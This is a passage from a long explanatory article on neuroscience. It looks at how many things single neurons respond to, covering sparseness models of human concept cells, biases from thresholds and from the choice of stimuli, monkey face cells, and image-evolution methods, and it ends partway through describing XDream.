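About 80% of the units that respond to exactly two pictures belong to the more responsive group, as do 99% of those that respond to three. A response to just one more picture can therefore change a researcher's estimate of how many things a neuron responds to from about 10 to about 260.

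These calculations assume that the pictures are a random sample of what the patient knows. The estimates also come only from the hippocampus and apply only to the kind of pictures the patients saw.

### The neurons that nobody reports

Reporting only the units that responded also overstates the share of more responsive units. In the two-group model, a unit from the more responsive group has a 92% chance of responding to at least one of 97 pictures, compared with 9% for a unit from the ultra-sparse group. As a result, the more responsive group makes up 6% of all units but about 39% of those that respond.

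The distortion is worse with fewer pictures. With 20, the same 6% would make up about 57% of the responsive units. With 500, they would make up about 14%, because many of the ultra-sparse units would have responded to at least one picture.

Leaving out the unresponsive units also raises the average share of pictures that a unit responds to. In the hippocampus, the 175 responsive units responded to an average of 1.7 pictures, or 1.8% of the set, but the average across all 1,194 units was 0.26%. An average over only the responsive units can't fall below one picture, which is about 1% of a set of 97. It would be about 1% even if every neuron in the region were a grandmother cell.

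Collins and Jin argue that this bias can explain why earlier studies found little sign of grandmother cells. They point to a study in another species that used 20 pictures of faces and had 14 responsive neurons. Their model predicted that about two of the 14 would be highly selective, and the study reported two. They attach no significance to the exact match, and the prediction relies on their doubtful reading of the 2005 data. But their general point still holds, because a study of responsive neurons can't show how the unresponsive ones encode anything.

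The proportion of unresponsive units is similar in later recordings. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, 25 patients saw 100 pictures of objects, ten from each of ten categories. Of 4,917 units, 785 (16%) responded to at least one picture, so a description based only on the responsive units would leave out 84% of those recorded.

### How far to trust the two groups

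The model fits the counts from the entorhinal cortex as well as those from the hippocampus, with 5% of entorhinal units at a sparseness of 3.2% and 95% at 0.05%. The fit is poorer in the amygdala, and the model fails in the parahippocampal cortex, where Magyar and Collins say a different or more general model is needed. In that region, 36 of the 49 responsive units responded to more than one picture, compared with 62 of 175 in the hippocampus. Mormann and colleagues also found that parahippocampal neurons responded earlier and less selectively than neurons in the other three regions.

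A good fit doesn't prove that there are exactly two kinds of neuron. Most ultra-sparse units responded to no pictures or to one, so we can learn little from the counts beyond the units' average sparseness. For example, if half of them had a sparseness of 0.2% and the other half never responded to anything, the model would predict about 104 units with one response and 27 with two. This version fits the observed numbers, 113 and 30, about equally well. But the responsive half would each respond to about 20 things out of 10,000, twice as many as before.

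A neuron's group may also depend on the subject of the pictures. Magyar and Collins suggest that a neuron that almost never responds to famous people might respond much more often to tunes, or vice versa. They expect the overall proportion of neurons in each group to be similar for other subjects the patients know well, but this can't be tested with these data.

Some of the responses may also be false alarms. The 1,194 hippocampal units and 97 pictures make about 116,000 unit-picture pairs, and the ultra-sparse group accounts for only about 109 responses. If random bursts of firing passed the response test once in every thousand pairs, they could account for all 109. The strict threshold, five standard deviations above normal firing, should make false alarms much rarer than that, but Magyar and Collins fitted the counts without subtracting any false alarms. If some of the responses were false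 alarms, the ultra-sparse neurons would be even sparser than estimated.

Multi-units have a similar effect, because a cluster of two neurons responds whenever either of them does. Magyar and Collins repeated the analysis assuming that 34% of the units were single neurons and the rest were pairs. For the hippocampus, the more responsive group shrank to 4% of neurons, with a sparseness of 2.4%, and the sparseness of the other 96% fell from 0.1% to 0.06%.

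All these figures also depend on treating responses as all-or-nothing. The Treves–Rolls measure, a widely used alternative, uses the firing rate for every picture, dividing the square of the average rate by the average of the squared rates. Suppose a neuron fires one spike to each of 99 pictures and ten spikes to the remaining one. The threshold method gives a sparseness of 1%. The average is 1.09 spikes and the average of the squares is 1.99, so the Treves–Rolls measure gives 1.09²/1.99, or about 60%.

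Magyar and Collins argue that this makes the Treves–Rolls measure misleading for neurons with rare, strong responses, because weak background firing can dominate the result. In their view, this is why the average of 34% reported for neurons in the monkey hippocampus doesn't contradict their own figure of 0.1%. The argument is convincing for neurons that are nearly silent between strong responses, but less so for neurons that fire steadily and vary their rate from picture to picture. Magyar and Collins accept that a threshold makes less sense for those neurons.

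### Ten to thirty things

The two-group model supports part of the concept-cell idea. Most hippocampal neurons seem to respond far more selectively than Waydo and colleagues' average suggests, and most of the units that respond to a single picture belong to this ultra-sparse group. But even a neuron with a sparseness of 0.1% responds to too many things to be a grandmother cell: about 10 to 30 if the patient knows 10,000 to 30,000, or about 6 to 18 after correcting for multi-units.

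Neurons that never fire during a recording could close the gap. If there were nine such neurons for every one detected, and they were otherwise like the ultra-sparse group, the group's average sparseness would fall by a factor of about ten. With the correction for multi-units, it would be about 0.006%, or roughly one thing per neuron. Collins and Jin concluded that the 2005 data were compatible with grandmother cells by assuming about 30 neurons for every one detected. But they had no data on how many silent neurons were near the wires in these patients, or on whether those neurons would respond to any picture.

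The number of things a person knows is just as uncertain. Magyar and Collins think that 10,000 to 30,000 is much too low, because people know tens of thousands of words and can remember thousands of pictures seen in a single day. If a "concept" can also be a memory of a particular event, they argue, the total could easily be hundreds of thousands or millions. At the same sparseness, each neuron would then respond to many more concepts, so they conclude that even their low estimate of concepts per neuron is much too high for the simplest version of the grandmother-cell idea.

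That version assumes that a picture brings only one concept to mind. If it brings several to mind at once, a neuron may respond even when its own concept isn't in the picture. Magyar and Collins express this as

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per neuron) / total concepts

With a million concepts and a sparseness of 0.06%, the number of concepts each picture activates multiplied by the number each neuron represents must equal 600. At one extreme, each picture activates one concept and each neuron helps represent 600; at the other, each neuron represents one concept and each picture activates 600 related concepts and memories. We can't distinguish between these possibilities by counting how many pictures a neuron responds to, because the counts don't show whether the things that activate it are related.

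## What happens when human neurons are shown more, and differently chosen, pictures?

The experiments described so far mostly used about a hundred pictures, many chosen because they meant something to the patient, and often showed each one six times. Later researchers changed the pictures, the number of repetitions and the rule for counting a response, often all at once. At one end of the range of results are neurons that fire in much the same way to every picture of one person, and at the other are neurons that respond to a quarter of the objects in a test.

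Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, reported the highest figure. They recorded 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala while patients told objects apart in a single viewing session. The average fraction of objects encoded was 26%. In the hippocampus, 28% of the neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one, compared with 30% and 19% in the amygdala. For a patient who knows 10,000 things, 26% would be 2,600 things per neuron, almost 50 times Waydo and colleagues' estimate.

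The 26% is probably not an average over all 432 neurons. About half of them encoded no object and nearly a fifth encoded only one, so for the overall average to be 26%, the remaining 30% or so would have had to encode most of what the patients saw. If the average covers only neurons that encoded something, it overstates how broadly a typical neuron responds, as any average over only responsive units does.

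Valdez and colleagues note that the neurons previously found to encode a single object were recorded in patients who saw the objects many times, and that repeated viewing might itself make neurons more selective.

The best evidence suggests that adaptation has only a small effect on selectivity. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* (Reber, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) compared neurons' responses to a picture when the preceding picture came from the same category and when it came from a different one. After a picture from the same category, neurons in the amygdala fired just as strongly to their best picture, but their firing to the second-best picture fell by about a tenth of their maximum rate, which made them more selective. In the other regions, firing to the best picture fell too, which looks more like fatigue. The experiment tested related pictures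 in succession, not dozens of repeats of the same one, but a change of a tenth is far too small to turn a neuron that encodes a quarter of all objects into one that encodes 1%. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) also cites recordings in which neurons responded to their concept the first time it appeared.

The counting rule is a more likely cause, since a looser threshold alone more than doubled Kolibius and colleagues' count of concept neurons.

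### Ten birds instead of one

If a set of pictures contains only one bird, nobody can tell a neuron that responds only to that bird from one that responds to all birds. The experiment in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* addressed this by using ten pictures from each of ten fairly narrow categories, including birds, insects, fruit and musical instruments. All the patients saw the same pictures ten times each, and none showed relatives or favourite celebrities. For each picture, they pressed a button to say whether the object was man-made or natural.

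Even with so many neighbours in the set, many of the 785 responsive units still responded to only one picture. The share was 57% in the hippocampus, 54% in the entorhinal cortex, 43% in the amygdala and 35% in the parahippocampal cortex. The hippocampal figure was 65% in Mormann and colleagues' earlier recordings, but the two experiments differ in other ways, so the drop is only a rough guide to the effect of the neighbours. When a unit responded to several pictures, they were often from the same category. If responses were unrelated to category, any picture that triggered a unit would be expected to share its category with only about one in eleven of the unit's other effective pictures.

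The chance that a given picture activated a given unit was between about 0.25% and 2%, depending on the region and the category. Pictures of food had the highest chance, especially in the amygdala. These figures are close to Waydo and colleagues' average of 0.54% and far below 26%, although the researchers hadn't chosen the pictures to suit the patients.

Using the same recordings, the researchers also scored every unit's response to every picture, including responses that did not pass the threshold, and compared the patterns of scores across all the units in a region. Pictures from the same category produced more similar patterns than pictures from different categories. This held even among units that had not passed the threshold for any picture. A classifier that learned the categories from half the pictures could also recognise them in the other half. So a unit that the threshold classes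 as unresponsive may still fire slightly more to birds than to furniture.

These results don't show whether the units were sensitive to meaning or to appearance. The researchers checked four simple measures of physical resemblance, such as the average difference between two images' pixels, and none reproduced the grouping by category. But birds share visual features such as beaks, wings and feathers, and comparing pixels misses most of this resemblance. A better test needs a measure of visual resemblance that captures such features.

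### Does a neuron respond by degrees?

A neuron's response can be all-or-none, meaning that it fires at full strength to its concept and at its normal rate otherwise. It can also be graded, meaning that the neuron fires most to one thing and progressively less to things that are less similar to it, a decline shown by a tuning curve. The difference matters for limited-stimulus bias because a graded response has no natural cutoff, so the number of things the neuron "responds to" depends on where the experimenter sets the threshold.

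Reber and colleagues checked whether responses were graded in the 211 units that had responded to at least four of the 100 pictures. For each unit, they ranked the pictures by how strongly the unit fired. Firing strength varied between pictures in every region, which they took as more consistent with a tuning curve than with all-or-none responses.

The researchers acknowledge that ranking pictures by response produces a downward slope whatever the neuron does. Suppose a neuron fires an average of four spikes to each of four pictures, with ordinary random variation, and the patient sees each picture ten times. The four measured averages will typically differ from the true value by about 0.6 spikes. When they are sorted, the highest will be about 4.7 and the lowest about 3.3, so the curve falls by almost 30% even though the neuron responds equally to all four pictures. The 211 units are also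 only 27% of the responsive units. On Magyar and Collins's model, hardly any hippocampal unit that responds to four pictures belongs to the ultra-sparse group, so we can learn little from these units about the neurons that look most like concept cells.

Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, reached the opposite conclusion with a very different design. Six patients took part in 16 sessions. For each person in the test, they saw three photographs and the written name, and heard the name spoken by a computer. Each stimulus was presented 30 times. Of 450 units, 35 responded, and 28 of those responded to only one person. To decide which people activated a unit, the researchers used a threshold of five standard deviations above normal firing. They lowered it to four for the individual photographs and names, so that a response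 just below the first threshold wouldn't be counted as no response.

The extra repetitions let researchers test whether a unit fires equally to different photographs of the same person. If a unit's true averages for two photographs were ten spikes and eight, with ordinary random variation, a standard test would detect the difference about one time in five with six presentations of each photograph, and about three times in four with 30.

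Rey and colleagues found few differences between a unit's responses to different photographs of the same person. When two photographs of a person both activated a unit, the strength of the responses differed significantly in 20% of pairs and their timing in 8%. A decoder that used the number of spikes to predict which photograph the patient saw did better than chance in only seven of the 35 units. Responses to a photograph and a name differed more often, in strength for about 35% of pairs and in timing for about half.

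This is good evidence that these neurons respond in mostly the same way to different photographs of the same person, but weaker evidence against graded responses to different people. In the sessions that Rey and colleagues illustrate, the patient saw or heard 20 stimuli covering only four people or things, which is too few to show whether responses are graded. The researchers also compared their results with earlier recordings of units that responded to pictures of two different people, and found that response strength differed significantly in only 14% of pairs. But both pictures in each pair had to pass the response threshold, which excluded the weak, partial responses that would be the best evidence of grading.

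### A map of faces

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, used far more pictures and a much better measure of visual resemblance. They asked whether neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated people are responding to faces that look alike. They worked through these steps:

1. The patient looks at 500 photographs, ten of each of 50 celebrities, for one second each. To keep the patient's attention, the task is to press a button whenever the same photograph appears twice in a row.
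2. The researchers put the same photographs through VGG-16, an artificial network trained to recognise faces, and record the activations of the units in one of its layers. Each photograph becomes a list of thousands of numbers.
3. A method called t-SNE turns each list into a point on a flat map, placing photographs with similar lists close together. The neurons' responses play no part in drawing the map.
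4. For each neuron, the researchers weight every point by how strongly the neuron fired to that photograph, then smooth the result into a continuous surface.
5. They shuffle the responses among the photographs 1,000 times and redraw the surface each time. Places where the real surface is higher than chance would explain (P < 0.01) form the neuron's response region, provided they make up a large enough patch.

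In the main experiment, 1,577 neurons from 12 patients fired often enough to analyse. A neuron counted as an identity neuron if its firing differed between celebrities (P < 0.05) and its response to at least one of them was two standard deviations above its average response to all of them. Of the 155 that qualified, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to more than one, with an average of about 2.5.

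For 42 of those 102 neurons, which Cao and colleagues call feature neurons, all the celebrities they responded to fell in a single region of the map. Each region covered about 2% to 10% of the map, and the faces within it shared features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness. Cao and colleagues found feature neurons only with maps drawn from the later layers of the network. No single layer gave more than 30, so the total of 42 combines results from several layers.

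The researchers can test a region found this way by working out where a new face falls in the feature space and checking whether the neuron fires more if the face is inside the region. Cao and colleagues report that the regions do predict responses to new faces. This is important evidence, because a region that came from a few random bursts of firing would not predict those responses.

### The same method with objects

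Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, repeated the procedure with objects, recording 3,173 neurons across four experiments. The main experiment used 500 pictures from 50 categories and ResNet, a network trained to recognise objects. Of the 874 neurons active enough to analyse, 89 had response regions, each containing about 22 pictures on average, from five or six categories. The researchers validated the regions with new pictures and got similar results with other networks and other ways of drawing the map.

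Categories explained only some of the responses. Of the 89 feature neurons, 33 did not count as selective for any category. One picture in the "apple" category showed a room with pictures of apples in it, and the network placed it among the indoor scenes with chairs. A neuron that responded to chairs also fired more to this picture. On the map, this fits the neuron's other responses, although going by the category labels alone it would have seemed an odd response to an apple.

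Only 89 of the 874 neurons qualified as feature neurons, and some of those were probably false positives. If 5% of neurons would pass the test by chance, about 44 would be expected to qualify. Twice that many is very unlikely to be luck, but nobody can tell from this test alone which half of the 89 are real.

The table compares the designs. It includes the 2005 experiment that found the Jennifer Aniston neuron.

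| Experiment | Stimuli | Times each appeared | Rule for a response | Result for responsive units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 experiment | About 89 pictures | 6 | Five standard deviations above normal firing | Average of 2.8% of pictures |
| *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge* | 100 pictures in 10 categories | 10 | Established test for each picture | 35–57% responded to one picture only |
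| Rey and colleagues | Three photographs and two forms of name per person | 30 | Five standard deviations, then four | 28 of 35 responded to one person |
| Cao and colleagues, faces | 500 photographs of 50 celebrities | 1 | P < 0.05, and two standard deviations above the average for all celebrities | Average of 2.0 celebrities (4%) |
| Cao and colleagues, objects | 500 pictures in 50 categories | 1 | P < 0.05, and 1.5 standard deviations above normal firing | Average of 4.0 categories (8%) |

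Most of these experiments required 500 to 600 presentations per session, and the ten-category experiment required 1,000, so showing more things generally meant showing each one less often. Neurons also appear to respond to more of the stimuli when the rule for counting a response is looser. This trend is only suggestive, because the percentages refer to pictures in one case and categories in another, but it agrees with the other evidence on thresholds.

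### Arruda and Quian Quiroga's reply

Arruda and Quian Quiroga dispute the idea that feature neurons respond to appearance. Quian Quiroga led the 2005 experiment, and both regard concept cells as the building blocks of memories for events. Their five main criticisms are of the face study, not the object study.

The first objection is that patients saw each photograph only once. This is a serious problem for any claim about a particular photograph, such as the one with pictures of apples in the object study. It matters less for claims about people, because each celebrity appeared in ten photographs and a neuron had to respond to the celebrity on average across them.

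They also consider the response threshold too weak, so that many responses could be false positives. They describe it as two standard deviations above baseline, but the rule actually compared each celebrity with the average for all 50 and also required a significant difference between celebrities. The concern is still justified. If responses varied only at random, following a normal distribution, at least one of the 50 celebrities would exceed two standard deviations about 68% of the time. Most of the 5% of neurons that pass the significance test by chance would therefore pass the threshold too. That makes about 54 false positives among the 155 identity neurons, or roughly a third.

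The third objection is that the regions look arbitrary and convoluted, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. A flat map of thousands of measurements distorts distances, so the exact outline of a region means little. Cao and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with the network's full set of measurements instead of the flat map. In the object study, pairs of categories that both activated a neuron were significantly closer together than pairs in which only one did. The effect was modest, about 0.4 standard deviations.

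Arruda and Quian Quiroga's argument from timing is weaker. They conclude that the responses probably reflect memory because they came after 438 milliseconds, much later than visual recognition. But that figure comes from neurons that responded to a single celebrity, whereas feature neurons responded to several. Also, a late response can still depend on what a face looks like.

Their most important objection is that people who look alike may also be related in the patient's mind. Two actors of similar age and appearance may play similar roles or appear in the same films. The responses of a neuron that fires to both would then form a neat region on a map of faces, even if the neuron responds only to the association. Looks are unlikely to explain one of Arruda and Quian Quiroga's examples, a neuron that fired to photographs of Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren, who also acted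 in the *Rocky* films.

Cao and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They asked five of the patients to rate how closely they associated each pair of celebrities, then compared these ratings with visual similarity. Of the 62 neurons compared, 16 followed visual similarity only, six followed association only, 21 followed both and 19 followed neither. The two explanations can't be separated for the 21 that followed both. But the 16 that followed only visual similarity are hard to explain by association, unless the ratings missed connections that mattered to the patient. Feature neurons also showed no significant difference between celebrities the patient knew and those the patient didn't. If a neuron responded only to remembered associations, it should have responded less to celebrities the patient didn't know.

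### Do later papers settle it?

Two other papers from the same research group, which appeared a few months before the reply, are relevant to the dispute. Both used 500 pictures of objects in the same kind of task, but did not add the repeated presentations that Arruda and Quian Quiroga wanted.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, replaced the artificial network's map with one that arranged the pictures by responses recorded in the ventral temporal cortex, a visual area that sends input to the MTL. MTL neurons had response regions on this map too, which makes it less likely that the regions are a quirk of VGG-16 or t-SNE. But objects close together on the map were alike in both appearance and meaning, and Cao and colleagues describe the neurons as responding to both kinds of similarity. The map therefore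 cannot separate responses to appearance from responses to meaning.

Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, tried to separate visual features from meaning by using a different network for each, but the two sets of features were still correlated. In the MTL, they analysed 285 electrode contacts, each of which picks up the combined activity of many neurons. When they compared overall patterns of similarity, 31 contacts followed meaning, more than chance would explain, but the number that followed appearance was not significant. When they predicted the responses directly from the features, 51 contacts followed appearance and 38 followed meaning. Their recordings of single neurons confirmed that the MTL carries information about meaning.

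The false-positive objection is therefore much weaker, because regions appeared in several experiments and predicted responses to new pictures. The objection about meaning remains, and Wang and colleagues' results give it some support, although they come from objects, not faces. Researchers could make more progress by repeatedly showing pictures of unrelated people who look alike and related people who don't.

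### Choosing the next picture during the recording

In the experiments above, researchers chose the pictures before the final test began. Such a set will contain few pictures close to what any particular neuron responds to most strongly, so a neuron with a graded response can look all-or-none.

Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes to a picture of an apple, eight to a pear, six to a plum, four to a carrot, two to a loaf of bread and none to a spanner, and the experimenter counts five or more spikes as a response. In a set with the apple, the spanner and 98 pictures of people and buildings, the neuron responds to one picture and looks like an apple neuron. If the set also contains the pear and the plum, it responds to three and looks like a fruit neuron. The carrot and the bread would never count as responses, although the neuron's weaker firing to them shows that its response fades gradually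 across foods.

*Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, a preprint from October 2025, reports an experiment designed to find such neighbours. In its closed-loop procedure, a computer analysed the neurons' firing in real time. When a picture produced a response, the computer chose new pictures to show the patient according to how similar they were in meaning to that picture. The researchers could then plot a neuron's firing against this semantic distance, which a fixed set of a hundred unrelated pictures rarely allows.

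They found that concept cells fired less as the pictures became less similar in meaning. Neurons varied in how wide a range of meanings they responded to and how steeply their firing declined, with the steepest declines in the hippocampus. Taken together, the neurons in a region responded more strongly to certain categories, such as food in the amygdala, where the 100-picture experiment had also found the most responses to food. Measures that treated meaning as continuous matched the activity of the whole population of neurons better than measures based on separate categories or on networks of linked concepts.

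Steep curves in the hippocampus would explain why neurons there look so selective with ordinary sets of pictures. If firing drops sharply even for concepts close in meaning, a neuron will respond to one picture in a set with one fruit, and perhaps to only two or three in a set with ten. Steep curves also make the closed-loop result compatible with Rey and colleagues' finding. Different photographs of Jackie Chan share the same point on a scale of meaning, so a neuron can respond equally to all of them and still respond more weakly to another martial-arts actor.

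A graded average curve does not show whether a neuron's individual responses are graded. A neuron that fires an average of five spikes to a pear may fire five every time, or it may fire ten on half the presentations and none on the rest. In the second case, each response is all-or-none and only its probability declines along the curve. Pictures chosen for their similarity to a successful one are good for tracing how the response changes around it, but they are less likely to reveal a second, unrelated thing that activates the neuron. Neurons that respond to unrelated things seem to be common. In Cao and colleagues' face study, 60 of the 102 neurons that responded to several celebrities responded to people in separate parts of the map. The closed-loop procedure therefore reduces the risk of giving a neuron too narrow a label, such as "apple" for a fruit neuron, but it does less to show that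 the neuron responds to nothing else.

### A whole film

A film shows far more variety than a set of still pictures, and its contents aren't chosen to suit particular neurons. Researchers recorded 2,286 units in 29 patients as they watched the full 83-minute romantic comedy *500 Days of Summer*. They labelled each frame by which of three main characters were visible, whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and whether there was a cut.

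Few units responded selectively to the film's content. Only 46, or 2%, responded reliably when Summer, the title character, appeared. The most common response was to camera cuts, which activated just over half the units in the parahippocampal cortex. A simple threshold on a single unit's firing usually predicted whether Summer was on screen only slightly better than chance.

An artificial network trained on other parts of the film then predicted the labels from the firing of all the units. Its score on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.36 for whether any person was visible and between 0.23 and 0.32 for the individual characters, all clearly better than chance but far from perfect. Units that individually responded to cuts contributed much of the information for predicting them, but the units most useful for predicting characters were not mainly those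 that responded selectively.

The test frames had to be well separated in time from the training frames. Successive frames look almost identical, so the network can score well by recognising the moment instead of the character. The score for Summer was 0.99 when frames were split at random, but fell to 0.31 with a gap of 32 seconds between training and test frames.

The small number of selective units is not evidence against concept cells. At Waydo and colleagues' average sparseness of 0.54%, only about 12 of 2,286 units should respond to any one person, so 46 is more than a code that sparse would predict. The labels recorded only who was visible, so if a concept cell fired when another character mentioned Summer's name, the analysis would have treated that as firing in her absence.

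## Do face cells in monkeys respond only to faces?

Face cells are neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Many of them lie in face patches, small areas of the inferotemporal (IT) cortex that a brain scan can locate. Researchers can test these cells much more thoroughly than a patient's neurons. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) used 1,525 photographs of faces and 1,392 pictures of other objects. Each picture appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a gap of the same length, so a monkey could see all 2,917 in about 15 minutes. A typical session with a patient takes about 30 minutes and covers only 100 pictures.

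### A hand, a toilet brush and 12 hours of paper cutouts

Charles Gross and his colleagues found the first face cells in the 1960s, largely by trying whatever objects were in the laboratory. In his autobiographical essay, *Charles G. Gross*, Gross recalls that their first recordings from IT cortex mostly used diffuse light, and only about a quarter of the cells responded. They also tried circles, edges and bars on about 30 units, and none responded. They then recorded from awake monkeys while holding up a wiggling finger, a burning cotton bud or a bottle brush. Most units responded vigorously, and the team called them "attention units".

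In a later experiment, after failing to activate a unit with any light stimulus, they waved a hand in front of the screen and the unit fired strongly. They spent the next 12 hours testing paper cutouts on it. The cutouts that worked best were those that looked most like the shadow of a monkey's hand, and no simple physical property explained the results. Soon afterwards they found a few cells that responded best to faces.

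As the stimuli changed, neurons in this region had therefore looked unresponsive, then sensitive to anything interesting, then selective for hands. The team also had reasons to expect face cells. Gross had visited Konorski, who predicted that IT cortex would contain neurons for faces and body parts, and Gross's department head often told stories about patients who could no longer recognise faces. These expectations made the team more likely to try a face and to notice the response, but didn't help them find out what else activated the cell. Oval toilet brushes, for instance, were often good stimuli for IT cells, and Gross never learned why.

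He firmly rejects the idea that face cells are grandmother cells, because each responds in varying degrees to a set of faces and never to just one. He thinks the human cells reported in 2005 come closer to being grandmother cells. But the patients were shown very few pictures, which may explain part of the difference.

### Simplifying an object until the response falls

In the early 1990s, Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues developed a more systematic method. They showed a monkey many objects, including models of animals and plants, and chose the one that activated a cell most strongly. They made a picture of it and removed or simplified one part at a time, checking the response at each step. When any further simplification made the response fall, they took what was left as the cell's critical feature. In one well-known case, they started with the head of a toy tiger and ended with two black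 shapes on a white square, which were enough to activate the cell.

This method corrects labels that are too narrow. The label "tiger cell" would have fitted the first test's results, but the simplified picture shows that the cell would probably respond to anything with a similar pattern. Such features could also explain why a single visual neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, an example from *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026).

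But the method can only remove features from the object it starts with. If a cell responds to the tiger's markings and also to a red curve that the tiger lacks, the experimenter will find the markings but not the curve. The result also depends on which simplifications the experimenter tries.

### Predicting a face cell from its responses to other things

Researchers have long known that face cells respond weakly to clocks and round fruit. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, asked whether these weaker responses are noise or come from the same tuning as the response to faces. They analysed recordings from sites in and around the face patches of macaques viewing hundreds of objects that were not faces. A site's graded responses to these objects predicted how strongly it favoured faces.

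As an invented example, suppose each picture has a score for how rounded the object is and another for how animal-like it is, and a cell's response above its normal rate is ten times the sum of the two.

| Picture | Rounded | Animal-like | Extra spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |
| Headless cat's body | 0.1 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Face | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16 |

The cell's response to the apple gives the weight for roundness, and its response to the body then gives the weight for being animal-like. With both weights, a researcher who had never shown the cell a face could predict that it would fire 16 spikes in response to one. The cell responds most to faces because they score highly on both properties, and the same rule determines its response to apples. In a test with only faces and forks, the cell would seem to respond only to faces.

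Describing real objects takes many more than two properties. Vinken and colleagues found that colour and simple measures of shape did not explain the link between face cells' responses to faces and their responses to other objects. Features from artificial networks trained to classify objects in general explained it better than features from networks trained on faces. They concluded that a face cell is best described by its direction in a general space of objects, and criticised studying a neuron only with its most effective stimulus.

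Bao and colleagues (2020), in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, had proposed such a space. They ran many pictures through AlexNet and reduced the resulting activations to the two dimensions along which the pictures varied most. One runs roughly from spiky to stubby objects and the other from inanimate to animate ones. Cells that prefer similar directions in this space lie near each other in IT cortex, and the face patches occupy the quarter of the map for stubby, animate things. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* reports that tree shrews also have cells that favour different parts of this space, including the part that contains faces.

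Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone, in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, found that face cells also respond to the part of a picture where a face would normally be, such as the area above a body, even when something else is there. A researcher who shows only objects cut out of their backgrounds would miss these responses, however many objects the set contains.

### Evidence that the cells serve face recognition

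Electrically stimulating face patches distorts how faces look but leaves the appearance of other objects largely unchanged. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) notes that this holds in humans as well as monkeys. If face cells treated faces like any other objects, stimulation should affect other objects too. The stimulation results are stronger evidence about what the patches do than any list of responses, but stimulation affects whole groups of cells, so it cannot show that any one of them responds only to faces.

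Face cells also carry detailed information about individual faces. The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* describes an experiment in which researchers reconstructed the faces a monkey had seen from the activity of 205 neurons. Each neuron's activity varied with a particular combination of facial features, and none represented a single person. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, dispute the claim that this "cracked the code" for recognising individuals. They point out that researchers had long before proposed a code spread over many neurons, and call the rival idea of one neuron per face a straw man. A computer can reconstruct a face from the cells' activity, but this does not show that the monkey recognises faces in the same way.

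### A code that changes after a tenth of a second

Shi and colleagues may have found why both sides had good evidence. They described each picture with 60 numbers from AlexNet, then estimated how much each number contributed to a cell's response. These 60 weights form the cell's axis, the direction in object space along which its firing rises fastest. They calculated one axis from the cell's responses to faces and another from its responses to everything else. If the cell follows the same rule for all objects, the two axes should match.

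Over the whole response, the cells' face and object axes did not match. The object axes consistently pointed towards the part of the space containing faces, which fits Vinken and colleagues' finding that responses to other objects reveal a preference for faces. The face axes pointed in many directions, and a cell's object axis explained none of the variation in its responses to different faces. Artificial units built to have a single axis did show matching face and object axes in the same analysis, which suggests that the mismatch in the cells did not arise simply because a model fitted to one kind of picture fails on another.

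Shi and colleagues found the difference by dividing the response into 20-millisecond windows. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two axes were aligned. Then, within 20 milliseconds, the face axis changed while the object axis stayed the same. The face axis clearly reversed in the two main dimensions of object space in 62% of cells in one face patch and 57% in another, and the cells became sensitive to finer differences between faces. A decoder trained on the early responses to faces failed completely on the later ones.

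Even with a large set of pictures, a researcher can mislabel a cell by averaging its responses over time. Suppose a cell fires more to rounder faces 90 milliseconds after a picture appears and more to narrower faces at 130 milliseconds. Its total spike count might be the same for both, so the cell would seem insensitive to face shape.

The strength of a response can also mislead. Pictures of animal bodies without faces activated the cells more strongly than some faces did, yet only the faces triggered the switch. Some degraded pictures of faces produced weak responses but still triggered it. If the switch marks when the patch starts processing a picture as a face, a simple threshold on firing would misclassify some of these pictures.

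Shi and colleagues think the switch shows the cells moving from detecting a face to telling faces apart, but The Transmitter quotes Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist not involved in the work, as saying that it could instead reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. Later responses gave better reconstructions of individual faces, which favours Shi and colleagues' view, but the monkeys were only looking at the pictures and did not have to identify anyone.

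Not every neuron in a face patch is a face cell. Only 54.5% of the 310 visually responsive cells in the first patch favoured faces by at least 0.2, a modest margin on a scale that divides the difference between average responses by their spread. *Fast face-selective responses in prefrontal face patches of the macaque* (2025) reports even smaller shares in face patches towards the front of the brain, along with a mixture of responses to faces and other things.

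### Letting a cell's firing guide the next picture

All these experiments still relied on pictures that somebody had chosen. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, instead let a neuron's firing guide a computer that made new images. The method, later named XDream, works as follows:

1. The computer starts with a group of random lists of numbers. An image generator, a network that turns such lists into pictures, makes one picture from each.
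2. The monkey looks at the pictures while the researchers record how strongly the neuron fires to each one.
3. A genetic algorithm keeps the lists whose pictures produced the strongest responses. It combines parts of them and adds small random changes to make a new group of lists.
4. The generator turns the new lists into pictures, and the cycle repeats for many generations.

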